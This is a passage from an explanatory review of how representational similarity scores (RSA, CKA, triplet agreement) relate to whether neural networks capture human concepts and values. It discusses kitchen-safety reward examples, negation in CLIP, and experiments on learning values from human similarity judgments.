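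Rare features, present in 10% of the training data, also took up less variance than equally difficult common features, present in 50%. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a network learns a rare feature later because fewer examples contain it. But rarity also lowers variance directly, as with unsafe kitchens. If both features moved the representation by the same distance, the rare one would still have only 36% of the common one's variance.

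Danger in a kitchen could easily be both hard to detect and rare. A knife at the counter's edge is dangerous only if a toddler can reach it, so the encoder has to combine two facts, and most kitchens are safe. But harder features aren't always represented more weakly. In one experiment with images of single objects, residual networks (a common design in which some connections skip layers) represented shape more strongly than colour, even though shape took longer to learn. The order reversed when the images contained several objects and the networks had to give yes-or-no answers.

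A feature can also have considerable influence on a network's answers while accounting for a small share of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues calculated the difference between the network's representations with a feature present and absent, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This let them flip the network's answer about either feature for every test item without affecting its answers about the other. Flipping answers about the hard feature took a smaller change to the representation than flipping answers about the easy one.

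The imbalance can carry over to whatever is learned from the representation. In another experiment, new classifiers had to predict a label that depended equally on the easy and hard features. When both features were good predictors, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one. A reward function could go wrong in the same way. If unsafe kitchens in the training data also tended to be cluttered, and the encoder represented clutter more strongly, the robot might learn to avoid clutter even though its encoder also represents safety.

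Changing the similarity measure may not solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) point out that we could ignore variance and count every direction equally, but many directions are noise. In their two-question network, only two directions can affect the answers, so nearly all the weight would go to directions that have no effect on them.

### High scores between networks that use different features

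Two systems can get a high similarity score even if they rely on entirely different features, as long as those features occur together in the test items. Suppose the human distance between two kitchens is 0 if both are safe or both are unsafe, and 1 otherwise. A robot's encoder represents only the lighting, so its distance is 0 if both kitchens are bright or both are dim, and 1 otherwise.

If a test has two dim, unsafe kitchens and two bright, safe ones, the two tables of distances are identical and the RSA score is 1. If it has one kitchen of each combination of brightness and safety, the score is −0.5. Both tests use the same robot encoder and differ only in the choice of kitchens.

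In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) produced this effect in trained networks. They measured how far apart an ordinary image classifier represented ten categories, such as dogs and ships. They then added a single coloured pixel to each image at a position that revealed its category. The positions followed the classifier's distances, so categories that it represented as similar had their pixels close together.

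A second network trained on these images learned to rely on the pixel alone. It classified images perfectly when the pixel was there and did no better than chance without it, while the ordinary classifier ignored the pixel. The researchers then compared the two networks:

- On images with the pixel, their RSA score was close to that of two ordinary classifiers.
- On images without the pixel, it was low.
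- When the researchers placed the pixels without regard to the classifier's distances, the score was much lower even on images with the pixel.

The same approach worked for comparisons with brains. The researchers added a small patch to photographs from an experiment on macaques, positioning it according to the distances in the monkeys' brain activity. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched this activity as well as a network trained on the normal photographs did.

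A natural confound seems unlikely to follow a brain's distances this closely, so the last experiment placed the pixels without using brain data. The images came from six categories in a hierarchy, where the animate ones split into humans and animals, and each of these into bodies and faces. The researchers put the pixels of related categories near each other. The resulting network matched human brain activity as well as one trained on natural images did, while placing the pixels at random gave a significantly lower score. Many real features could have a similar structure, since dogs look more like cats than like ships in colour and texture as well as in shape.

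Dujmović and colleagues say that their results don't show whether such confounds explain the high scores in published comparisons. Researchers can check for a particular confound by using test items that separate the features, such as bright kitchens that are unsafe. But they have to suspect the confound first, which is difficult with photographs that vary in thousands of ways.

### Low scores when nothing is lost

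Scores can also fall sharply when a network has lost nothing. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022), the researchers copy a representation, leave a subset S of the items where they are, and move all the others a distance c in one direction. They prove that as c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) · √D.

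Here ρ is the share of items in S, x is an item's representation in the centred original, and D is an estimate of how many dimensions the items effectively occupy. When S is small, the first factor is close to zero, which usually makes the whole expression small.

In the earlier example with ten features and 1% unsafe kitchens, let S be the unsafe ones. Moving the safe kitchens away from them lowers CKA towards 0.013. If they move along the safety feature, the encoder still represents all ten features and separates safe from unsafe kitchens more clearly. Robot A scored 0.9999 in the same example without representing safety at all.

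Davari and colleagues confirmed the effect on a network that classifies small photographs. They moved some of the representations in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between categories. CKA between the original and altered representations dropped to nearly zero, although a single linear classifier could still sort both with over 90% accuracy. Moving the representation of just one image out of thousands could also change CKA a lot, but only if it was moved very far.

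They then trained the network to change the CKA between its own layers while keeping its outputs the same. Its accuracy was 85.9% at first, 85.5% after they raised the scores between all layers, and 85.4% after they lowered them. They could also make the table of scores look like a Christmas tree or a carrot. In one of the altered networks, they found that part of a single category had moved far away from everything else, much as in the theorem.

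A high score between early layers can be just as uninformative. Davari and colleagues compared a network that had learned real categories with one that had memorised random labels and one that was untrained. The early layers had fairly high CKA scores, but their filters looked very different, and probes showed that the layers weren't equally useful.

More recent work shows the mismatch between score and accuracy even more clearly. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes a way to change an image classifier step by step while constraining its outputs on 512 photographs. Steering these steps towards a low CKA with the original brought the score below the reference value for an untrained network, while accuracy fell by less than 1%. Random changes that reduced accuracy by as much left CKA above 0.98. Even random changes that reduced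 the classifier to guessing left CKA substantially higher than the steered ones did, so choosing between these copies by their similarity to the original would favour the broken one.

CKA can also fall without deliberate steering. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a limit on the CKA between a representation and a copy of it with strong noise added in many irrelevant dimensions. If the original occupies k dimensions and the test has P items, CKA is at most about √(k/P). With 10 dimensions and 1,000 items, the limit is about 0.1, even though the copy still contains the whole original.

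A more local version of CKA, which gives weight mainly to items that are close together, avoids some of these problems. Its score didn't change when Davari and colleagues moved one cluster of points away from another in an artificial test, but they warn that it may capture only trivial relationships between neighbours. It also depends more on the choice of images. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), it needed 30,000 images to give stable values, while linear CKA needed 10,000.

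Davari and colleagues suggest using several measures together, but they don't conclude that researchers should stop using CKA. Some of the changes they studied may rarely occur in practice, and they recommend caution mainly when nobody knows exactly how a model was trained, as with many downloaded models.

Another option is *model stitching*, which tests function directly. It joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trainable layer, often a linear map, and measures how well the combined network does its task. Differences that the later layers don't use then have no effect on the result. But stitching tests only the task that the later layers perform. If we joined Robot A's encoder to a network that names the objects in a kitchen, the result would not show that safety was missing.

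### Do hard tasks force networks to agree?

Many of these failures involve networks that researchers edited or trained on artificial tasks. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that networks have much less freedom to differ when they must solve a hard task. For a network of a given size, a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two are more likely to resemble each other.

They distinguish two kinds of agreement between a layer of network A and the same layer of network B. In *weak alignment*, multiplying A's activations by a fixed matrix and adding a fixed vector gives B's activations for every input in the task, and the conversion loses no information. In *strong alignment*, each unit in A also has a counterpart in B with the same activity, apart from a constant factor. Their first theorem shows that weak alignment at two adjacent layers forces strong alignment at the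 earlier one, for all the units that the task uses. For the most common type of unit, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Each unit replaces negative values with zero. Its output therefore has a kink at the inputs where its value crosses zero.
2. If the next layer uses the unit, the kink shows up there as well.
3. Weak alignment at the next layer means that a linear conversion turns A's values into B's. Such a conversion can neither remove a kink nor create one, so both networks must have their kinks at the same inputs.
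4. Each used unit in A must therefore have a matching unit in B.

At least m/d of A's units have a match, where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the fewest units that any network of this design could use and still do the task as well as A does. If a layer has 500 units and the task needs at least 400, at least 80% of A's units there must have a match. Further theorems show that if two minimal networks for a hard task are weakly aligned at the final layer, they are aligned at all earlier layers. In approximate versions of the theorems, many units must still match approximately when weak alignment has small errors. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the choice of similarity measure matters little when tasks are hard enough.

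This is a serious reply to the claim that similarity scores are weak evidence about function. If people and models both have to solve hard visual tasks, those shared demands may well lead them to similar representations. But the theorem assumes weak alignment, a much stronger condition than a high CKA. Robot A scored 0.997, yet no linear conversion can recover safety from its encoder. The guarantee is also weaker for large networks. If the layer had 5,000 units and the task needed only 400, the theorem would guarantee a match for 8% of the units.

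The theorem also covers only what the task requires. Suppose two networks learn to name the objects in a kitchen, and the task doesn't depend on whether a toddler can reach the knife. The theorem then gives no reason to expect either network to represent this, and a minimal network would have no spare units to do so. Hard tasks can make networks agree on safety only if doing the task well depends on safety.

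Lampinen and colleagues consider two explanations for why researchers often find similarity between trained networks and brains. The first, which Yamins and Nayebi argue for, is that learning systems face the same constraints and so arrive at similar solutions. The second is that they all learn the easiest features, which then dominate every comparison. Both explanations predict high overall scores, but only the first gives us reason to expect agreement on the harder features too.

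## Which human distinctions do high-scoring models miss?

An overall score doesn't show which human distinctions a network shares. To find out, researchers can measure the network's agreement with people separately for each concept, such as animals or tools. Most of the networks in these studies have only moderate overall scores, but the breakdowns show how much a network's agreement with people can vary by concept.

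### Sorting triplets by concept

In their 2022 comparison of networks and people, Muttenthaler and colleagues split the THINGS triplets into 45 groups. They used VICE (Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings), a statistical model of people's choices that never sees the images. Like the 66-number lists described earlier, it gives every object a list of numbers, in this case 45, and many of them stand for a recognisable concept such as "animal" or "food". The sorting took two steps:

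1. Keep only the triplets for which VICE predicts the human answer. A network could in principle get all of these right, whereas the ceiling for the full data is 67%.
2. Take the two objects that people left together, add up their numbers concept by concept, and assign the triplet to the concept with the highest sum.

Suppose people see a dog, a duck and a spoon and remove the spoon. If the dog has 2.0 for "animal" and 0.1 for "food", and the duck has 1.6 and 0.7, the sums are 3.6 for "animal" and 0.8 for "food", so this is an animal triplet. Because the rule ignores the removed object, it is only a rough guide to what decided the answer. If people saw a dog, a cat and a snake and removed the snake, that would also be an animal triplet, but they must have removed the snake for some other reason, since all three are animals.

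Networks agreed well with people on food and animals but poorly on sports-related and royal objects. The training data made a large difference. Networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, did much worse on sports and royal objects than both image-text networks, which learn to match pictures with captions, and a classifier trained on three billion photographs. ImageNet networks also disagreed with people on 10–30% of the triplets where people's answers were most consistent, while the image-text networks made almost no errors on those triplets.

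No kind of network was best on every concept. On vehicles, image-text networks were among the worst, and some ImageNet networks were the best. The encoder with the higher total score can therefore be the worse one for the concept that matters.

### How much does a linear transformation recover?

A network can represent a concept and still disagree with people about it because other features dominate the distances between its representations. To test for this, Muttenthaler and colleagues learned a matrix W for each network and replaced every representation x with Wx. Using two thirds of the objects, they adjusted W to maximize the probability of people's choices, with a penalty on large entries. They then tested W on triplets containing only the remaining objects.

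| Network | Training data | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 37.0% | 51.4% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Images with captions | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| ViT-G/14 | Three billion labelled images | 53.9% | 61.2% |

Before the transformation, the large image-text network CLIP scored lower than AlexNet, a much older and simpler design. Afterwards, CLIP was almost seven points ahead and had closed about two thirds of the gap between its original score and the ceiling. Much of the information CLIP seemed to lack was already in its representation but was weighted incorrectly.

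The best networks still reached only 60–61.5%, compared with about 64% for VICE. This gap doesn't prove that the networks lack the remaining distinctions. VICE had learned from human judgments about the same objects it was tested on, and a nonlinear transformation, which Muttenthaler and colleagues didn't try, might recover more from the networks. They suspect that larger datasets alone won't close the gap, because image-text networks trained on 400 million to 6.6 billion images scored similarly.

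They also used linear regression to predict each of the 45 VICE numbers from the networks' representations. For the concepts that best explained people's choices, most networks accounted for over 70% of the variance. The fit was generally worse for less important concepts. Part of this decline may be statistical, since a concept that applies to only a few objects is harder to predict from any representation. But these less important concepts can still matter a great deal to a reward, as safety does in the kitchen example.

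### The same answers for different reasons

A person and a network can also agree on a triplet for different reasons. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, by Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, looks for such cases in VGG-16, an image classifier that neuroscientists often compare with human vision. The researchers computed the network's odd one out for 20 million triplets of photographs and fitted VICE to these choices, as they did with the human choices from THINGS. This gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

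The RSA score between the human and network representations was 0.55. When the researchers matched each human dimension with the most similar network dimension, the highest correlation was 0.80, and the rest declined gradually.

Two raters then looked at the photographs with high values on each dimension, without knowing whether the dimension came from people or a network. They classed each dimension as visual (such as "round" or "green"), semantic (such as "food-related"), mixed or unclear. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated for people, while VGG-16 had far more visual and mixed dimensions than people did. Four other networks showed the same visual bias, though it was smaller in CLIP.

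Even closely matched human and network dimensions could differ in important cases. One network dimension correlated strongly with the human "animal" dimension, but it had very low values for some photographs of animals and high values for cages and mesh. A robot that relied on this dimension to keep hot pans away from a pet hamster could make serious mistakes. Common tools for inspecting networks did little to reveal such differences. For example, when the researchers generated images to maximise a dimension, the images seemed to fit the label that people had given that dimension.

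Mahner and colleagues tested which dimensions mattered by removing them one at a time and measuring how the predicted choice changed. Across 10 million triplets, semantic dimensions mattered most for people, and visual or mixed ones mattered most for VGG-16. In a sizeable share of cases, people and VGG-16 gave the same answer but relied on very different dimensions. Triplet agreement counts these cases as successes. Similarly, the robot that represented only lighting got a perfect RSA score when all the dim kitchens in the test were unsafe and all the bright ones were safe.

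### Agreement at one level of abstraction but not another

Agreement also depends on how closely related the items are. For *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues collected a dataset called Levels, in which 473 people judged three kinds of triplet:

- **Class-boundary** triplets contain two images from one category and one from another.
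- **Fine-grained** triplets contain three images from the same category.
- **Coarse-grained** triplets contain images from three different categories.

Five people judged each triplet, and the majority answer counted as the human answer. The table compares four models with that answer. ViT-L is a large ImageNet classifier, DINOv1 was trained on images without labels, SigLIP is an image-text network, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is a multimodal language model that answered a written question about the three images. Random guessing would match the human answer 33% of the time.

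| Triplets | One person and the majority of the others | ViT-L | DINOv1 | SigLIP | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-boundary | 89.2% | 93.7% | 90.1% | 82.0% | 89.9% |
| Fine-grained | 65.9% | 40.8% | 62.9% | 53.4% | 61.3% |
| Coarse-grained | 61.9% | 35.5% | 52.4% | 46.9% | 61.3% |

ViT-L agrees with the majority on class-boundary triplets more often than individual people do, but it is barely better than guessing on coarse-grained triplets. An overall score can hide this weakness. If 90% of a test were class-boundary triplets and the rest were split evenly between the other two kinds, ViT-L would score 88% and individual people would score 87%.

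For example, suppose people's representations of six photographs lie along a line, with two lizards at 0 and 1, two dogs at 4 and 5, and two leaves at 20 and 21. A network puts the lizards in the same place but swaps the dogs and the leaves. The six photographs form 20 triplets. In the 12 that contain two images from one category, those two are always closest, so the network and people agree. In the other eight, which contain one lizard, one dog and one leaf, people pick the leaf as the odd one out and the network picks the dog. Both representations group each category tightly but order the categories differently.

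Training on category labels can easily produce this result. It teaches a network to separate lizards from dogs and leaves, but doesn't directly reward the network for placing lizards closer to dogs than to leaves. In one ImageNet classifier, the researchers found lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

Most of the networks did poorly on fine-grained triplets as well as coarse-grained ones. Only DINOv1 came close to the human level on the fine-grained triplets. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception to the weakness on coarse-grained triplets, where it nearly matches the agreement between people.

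Fine-grained distinctions may be more relevant to a reward than broad ones. For example, a kitchen with a knife at the counter's edge is in the same category as the same kitchen with the knife in a drawer. THINGS triplets never test a comparison like this because they always show three different kinds of object. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) points out that people's answers on these random triplets mainly reflect broad categories rather than finer features.

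Raising the THINGS score can therefore reduce agreement elsewhere. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tried two ways of making networks' representations more similar to people's. The simpler method learns a linear transformation from the THINGS judgments. The other method, AligNet, applies such a transformation to a strong image-text network, uses the result to label ten million new triplets, and trains other networks on those labels. The table shows the results for ViT-S, a small ImageNet classifier.

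| Test | Original | Linear transformation | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | 39.3% | 50.0% | 59.4% |
| Coarse-grained | 40.1% | 46.3% | 67.1% |
| Fine-grained | 51.3% | 43.4% | 58.9% |
| Class-boundary | 92.2% | 85.3% | 93.8% |

The linear transformation raised the THINGS score by almost 11 points but lowered fine-grained agreement by eight and class-boundary agreement by seven. It raised the THINGS score of all seven networks in the comparison but lowered fine-grained agreement in five of them.

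AligNet avoided the trade-off. It improved ViT-S on every test, and none of the seven networks lost fine-grained agreement, although DINOv1 didn't gain any. The researchers suggest the new labels combined people's broad categories with the finer structure the image-text network had already learned.

### Negation in image-text encoders

The captions "a person on the road" and "no person on the road" differ by one word but call for opposite actions from a self-driving car. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and training brings the representation of each image close to that of its caption. A car could use CLIP to check which caption is closer to its camera image. If the text encoder largely ignores "no", the two captions have almost the same representation, and the car's decision depends on a tiny difference between them.

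*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) introduced NegBench, a set of tests of how well models handle negation. In one test, a model picks the right description of an image from four options. Most CLIP-type models scored at or slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, and the best scored 39%. Two versions of CLIP designed to handle such language better didn't improve on the original, and neither did the newer encoders SigLIP and AIMV2. On chest X-rays, the accuracy of two medical models fell by 15.8% and 33.2% when the descriptions included negation.

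One likely cause is that captions usually describe what is in a picture. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of training captions contain a negation. It warns that the usual remedy, training the text encoder further on negated captions, can damage what the encoder already does well and may not carry over to new kinds of images.

*Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) describes two errors to test for: accepting a caption that denies something in the image, and rejecting a caption that correctly says something is absent. A car that accepts "no person on the road" when someone is there may hit them, while a car that rejects the caption when the road is empty will stop for no reason. Testing for only one of these errors could make an encoder look safer than it is.

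CLIP may not miss negation entirely, though. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) found evidence of a direction in CLIP's representation space that corresponds to negation, which they report in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*. Shifting representations along this direction made CLIP respond better to negated text without further training. A reward function might therefore be able to use the direction even though it has little effect on CLIP's ordinary distances. Sammani and colleagues also argue that the usual tests, which measure how well a model retrieves the right images or captions, can't reliably show whether it understands negation. They instead use multimodal language models as judges, since these typically handle simple yes-or-no questions about an image well. So the weakness seems to be specific to CLIP-type encoders rather than common to all current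 models.

The evidence on negation doesn't prove that a model can score high on human similarity and still miss a dangerous distinction, because NegBench doesn't report a human similarity score. CLIP is among the best networks on THINGS after a linear transformation, but that result is for its image encoder, which may separate an empty road from an occupied one well. People might also rate the two captions as quite similar, because both are about people and roads, and then a text encoder could score well while treating them as nearly the same.

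### Object concepts are not rewards

Few studies of this kind label states as safe or unsafe, so it is hard to tell which of these gaps would affect a reward. Poor agreement about royal objects probably wouldn't make a kitchen robot perform worse. But even perfect agreement about tools would show only that the robot groups knives with the right objects, not that its encoder represents how close a knife is to the edge of the counter.

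The way researchers find the concepts also limits what a breakdown can reveal. VICE infers its 45 dimensions from the similarity judgments. If people ignore danger when they compare photographs of objects, danger won't be one of the dimensions, and the breakdown can't show that a network lacks it. Keeping only the triplets that VICE predicts correctly makes this worse, because it can discard the few cases in which danger did decide the answer. Robot A could therefore agree with people on every concept in such a breakdown and still not represent safety.

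The participants also had no particular purpose in mind, and Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't account for how context affects similarity judgments.

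## Does a higher overall score make human values easier to learn?

People can give a robot feedback on only a few of its possible actions, so it has to guess how they would rate the rest based on how similar those actions are to the ones they rated. If its representation puts stealing candy close to stealing a purse, one penalty for the first also lowers the reward it expects from the second. A robot that groups actions as people do should therefore need less feedback and do less harm while it learns. This is the best argument for overall similarity scores, and it requires only that encoders with higher scores usually learn human values better.

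### Learning ten values from a table of similarities

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested this argument on 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper" and "Wear a scary costume to the costume party". For each of ten values, 20 people rated every action from 0 to 100, and the average rating became the action's reward. Another 200 people rated how similar pairs of actions were.

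The researchers also made a similarity table for each of 20 language models. For 16 models, they calculated distances between the model's representations of the descriptions. They asked the other four, all GPT models, to rate how related each pair of descriptions was. A model's overall score was the rank correlation between its table and the human one, as in RSA. The scores were low, from 0.06 to 0.40.

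A simple learner then used each model's table as its *kernel*, a function that gives the similarity of any two items. It predicted an action's reward from the rewards of similar actions and couldn't change the table. One run had three steps:

1. Pick 25 of the 50 actions at random for the learning phase.
2. Offer the learner ten of these actions at a time, 1,000 times in all. Each time it chooses one, favouring actions with a high predicted reward but sometimes trying uncertain ones. It then receives the human rating plus some noise and updates its predictions.
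3. Stop the updates and repeat the procedure with the other 25 actions, which the learner has never tried.

The first two columns of numbers in the table show how strongly a model's overall score correlated with the learner's average reward. The last two show how many of 1,000 choices were bad when the learner faced new actions using either the human similarity table or one that compares actions only by the length of their descriptions. A choice counts as bad if people's average rating of the action is below 50.

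| Reward | Correlation, learning phase | Correlation, new actions | Bad choices, human table | Bad choices, length table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 | 18 | 438 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.61 | 32 | 552 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.60 | 266 | 641 |
| Social status | 0.13 | 0.55 | 268 | 572 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.53 | 410 | 562 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | 0.45 | 75 | 561 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 | 75 | 547 |
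| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.35 | 3 | 430 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | 0.23 | 398 | 578 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 | 144 | 574 |
| Text length | – | – | 476 | 531 |

For nine of the ten values, models with higher scores earned more reward on new actions. The correlations are weaker in the learning phase, probably because a learner can remember the reward of an action it has already tried. Wynn and colleagues also blended each model's table with the human one, and the learner did better with every model and on every measure as the human share grew. This suggests that the similarities themselves help, and that the correlations don't arise only because better language models have higher scores.

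The individual correlations are less certain than they look. Wynn and colleagues report p-values below 0.0001 for nearly all of them, including the correlation of 0.08 for honesty. A correlation that weak can't have such a small p-value with only twenty models, so the calculation must treat each of about 2,000 runs as a separate data point. But runs with the same model aren't independent, because they share a similarity table. The weak correlations in the learning phase could easily be due to chance, but the stronger ones for new actions probably aren't.

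For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, models with higher scores made slightly more bad choices in the learning phase. Most of these choices were just below the cut-off of 50, and the same models made far fewer severely bad choices.

### When human similarities don't help

Difficulty is the clear exception among the ten values. Models with higher scores did no better on new actions, and Wynn and colleagues don't consider the negative correlation significant. They suspect that difficulty depends too much on each person's abilities for the average rating to reflect a shared idea of it. But the learner made 144 bad choices with the human table and 574 with the length table, so people's similarity judgments seem to contain information about difficulty. Perhaps the models with higher scores agree with people mainly on other aspects of the actions.

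Human similarities are not the best basis for learning every reward. In the control experiment in the last row of the table, the reward is the number of characters in the description. During the learning phase, the length table gave a higher average reward than the human table (80 against 70). On new actions, the learner with the human table made bad choices almost half the time. The learner with the length table did no better, which the researchers attribute to a few unlucky splits of the actions.

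Wynn and colleagues don't discuss this, but the control also suggests that even a perfect overall score leaves a learner with poor predictions about some human values. The human table has the highest possible overall score, 1, because it is the standard of comparison. Yet its results vary widely between values. Compared with the length table, it reduced bad choices by 99% for fairness but only 27% for compassion. Some of this variation may come from how the actions happened to split, or from how many of them people rated below 50.

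The researchers also let nine large language models choose actions directly, with past rewards listed in the prompt. The correlation between overall score and reward was only 0.1 in this test. Most of the models averaged less than one immoral choice per run, presumably because developers had already trained them on human preferences. A better representation could therefore hardly improve the result.

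### What the raters compared

The instructions asked people to "rate how similar the actions are on a scale of 0 to 100", without mentioning morality or any other value. If the raters had judged moral similarity instead, the main result would be almost circular. The experiment is much better evidence for overall scores because general similarity judgments helped with rewards that the raters weren't thinking about.

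However, the choice of actions favours this result. Wynn and colleagues took them from the "Justice" part of ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgments, and most concern what someone deserves or is entitled to. Of the 50 descriptions, 23 begin with "Refuse" or "Demand", and most of those 23 describe something unreasonable. If people group such actions by how reasonable they are, or even by their first word, the groups will partly match the moral ratings. Kitchens vary in many ways unrelated to safety, so general similarity may be much less informative about safety in kitchens than about morality in this set.

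A second set of experiments used simulated actions. Each action had a random morality score between −3 and 3. The earlier preprint with the same title, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), gives a formula for the similarity of actions i and j:

similarity = 6 − |mᵢ − mⱼ|,

where mᵢ and mⱼ are their morality scores. To lower a learner's overall score, the researchers replaced some of the morality scores with random numbers and recalculated the table. In over 2,300 runs of the published version, the overall score had a correlation of 0.65 to 0.75 with average reward, depending on the type of learner. Below a certain overall score, learners did worse than one that ignored similarity altogether.

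These strong correlations follow from the design. The similarity table covers only morality, so agreeing with it is the same as agreeing about morality. The table has no other features that could keep the score high when the learner loses the one that matters, unlike the ten-feature kitchen example.

### Why the theory leaves out concentrated errors

Wynn and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that learning gets worse as the overall score falls. They imagine a teacher and a student with different similarity tables. The student learns by Gaussian process regression, which predicts the reward of a new action as

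ŷ = k*ᵀ K⁻¹ y.

Here y lists the rewards of the training actions, K contains the similarities among those actions, and k* contains their similarities to the new action. The theory treats the entries of each table as independent random numbers with standard deviation σ. If the teacher's and the student's entries have correlation ρ, the differences between them have standard deviation σ√(2(1 − ρ)). A higher score therefore means smaller errors in the similarities.

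At a correlation of 0.99, the typical error is 0.14σ, but Chebyshev's inequality, on which the argument relies, allows up to 2% of the entries to be wrong by σ or more. If the errors are independent, those entries are scattered across the table and many of their effects cancel out, but real errors can be concentrated. In the earlier example with 1% unsafe kitchens, pairs of one safe and one unsafe kitchen make up 1.98% of all pairs, so nearly all of them could be wrong by σ or more without violating the bound.

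The next step of the argument has a more serious problem. To show how an error in the similarities affects the prediction, Wynn and colleagues assume that the new action is equally similar to both training actions, which removes the information a learner needs to tell good actions from bad ones.

Suppose the training actions are paying for a coffee, with reward 1, and stealing a quarter, with reward −1. Both happen in a shop, so the teacher gives them a similarity of 0.8, and every action has a similarity of 1 to itself. The formula then simplifies to

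ŷ = (similarity to paying − similarity to stealing a quarter) / (1 − 0.8).

The new action is stealing candy. Here are the predictions of the teacher and two students:

| | Similarity to paying | Similarity to stealing a quarter | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.75 | 0.95 | −1 |
| Student 1 | 0.65 | 0.85 | −1 |
| Student 2 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |

Each student gets two similarities wrong by 0.1. Student 1 makes the same error twice, so the errors cancel and the prediction stays correct. Student 2's errors go in opposite directions and remove the moral difference. In the simplified theory, both similarities are always equal, so anyone who learned from these two actions would predict a reward of 0 for stealing candy, however good their representation. The version for many training actions makes the same assumption, so it predicts the same reward for every new action and can't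 describe a student who is wrong only about the distinction that determines the reward.

The experiment with real actions supports one prediction of the theory, that errors in k* do more damage than errors in K. For morality, reward on new actions correlated at 0.77 with agreement with people on pairs of a training action and a new one, compared with 0.50 for agreement on pairs of training actions.

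### Is a high score necessary?

The 2023 preprint calls similarity to human representations a "necessary (although not sufficient)" condition for learning human values, while the published paper calls it "helpful (although not sufficient)". The weaker claim fits the evidence better, because the 20 models show only a trend, and Robot B in the kitchen example could learn the safety reward despite its very low score.

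A short overview by Sucholutsky and Griffiths, *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*, also makes the stronger claim, citing the preprint and describing similarity to people as a prerequisite for learning their values. It adds that the relation is U-shaped for learning from a few examples, with models very similar or very dissimilar to people doing better than those in between.

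The U-shape comes from Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*. They imagine a teacher describing a new object to a student by answering questions like "Is it closer to the cat than to the truck?" The student interprets each answer in terms of its own representation, in which the correct answer differs from the teacher's with probability ε. This is equivalent to a noisy phone line that randomly flips a share ε of the bits it carries. The useful information in each answer is

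C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε),

and the number of answers the student needs is proportional to 1/C. If ε is 0.1, the student needs 1.9 times as many answers as one who always agrees with the teacher. If ε is 0.3, it needs 8.4 times as many, and at 0.5 the answers are useless. At 0.9 the figure is 1.9 again, because a student who knows that most answers are reversed can reverse them back.

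They compared this prediction with the performance of 491 image models, using over 425,000 human judgments to measure the models' similarity to people. The models learned to sort small photographs into 100 categories after seeing between one and 80 examples of each. Those most similar to people did best, but models with very low similarity scores tended to do better than those with average scores. The pattern was the same for photographs that fool most image classifiers. The five models with the highest scores by Pearson correlation classified 60% of these photographs correctly, compared with 10% for the five closest to the average score and 31% for the five with the lowest scores.

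The results support the claim that a very high score is useful. Similarity to people could explain about 20% of the variation in how well models learned from a single example per category, which is a lot given how many other ways models differ. The effect was smaller for pictures of clothing and smaller still for handwritten digits, which look least like the images used in the similarity judgments. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that similarity is often sufficient for learning from few examples but not necessary.

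The explanation of the U-shape is less convincing. In the theory, the worst case is a model that agrees with people half the time. But the statistical test used each model's distance from the average model, which may not agree with people half the time. Some of the models at the low end also belong to the BEiT family, which scored very low on similarity but learned well from few examples. The left side of the U may therefore partly depend on which models were included.

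The theory also treats disagreements as random. In the example with 1% unsafe kitchens, leaving safety out of the encoder changes about 0.5% of triplet answers. With ε at 0.005, the formula implies that the robot needs only about 5% more answers to learn, but no number would be enough, because its errors are always about the same missing feature.

### Learning a reward from photographs

In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) studied how people learn a new reward. In each of 60 rounds, 82 participants chose one of two photographs from THINGS and then saw how many points each was worth. The points depended on a single property of the object, either how metallic, how food-related or how animal-related it was. No photograph appeared twice, so people had to work out the property and generalise,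 which they began to do within a few rounds.

The researchers tested 86 neural networks on the same task. For each round, they fitted a linear model to predict rewards from each network's frozen representation, using only the photographs the participant had already seen. They measured how well these predictions explained the participant's next choice. In a second task, 91 other people sorted photographs into two groups by the same three properties. The results below combine both tasks.

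The rewards came from a list of 49 numbers for each object, one per property, similar to the 66-number lists described earlier. Networks whose representations had a higher CKA with these lists predicted people's choices better, with a correlation of 0.67. This is probably the best evidence that an overall score is informative about reward learning, because the score covers all 49 properties while the reward depended on only one.

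But these were the three most prominent of the 49 properties, so CKA is especially sensitive to them. A reward based on a minor property would be a harder test.

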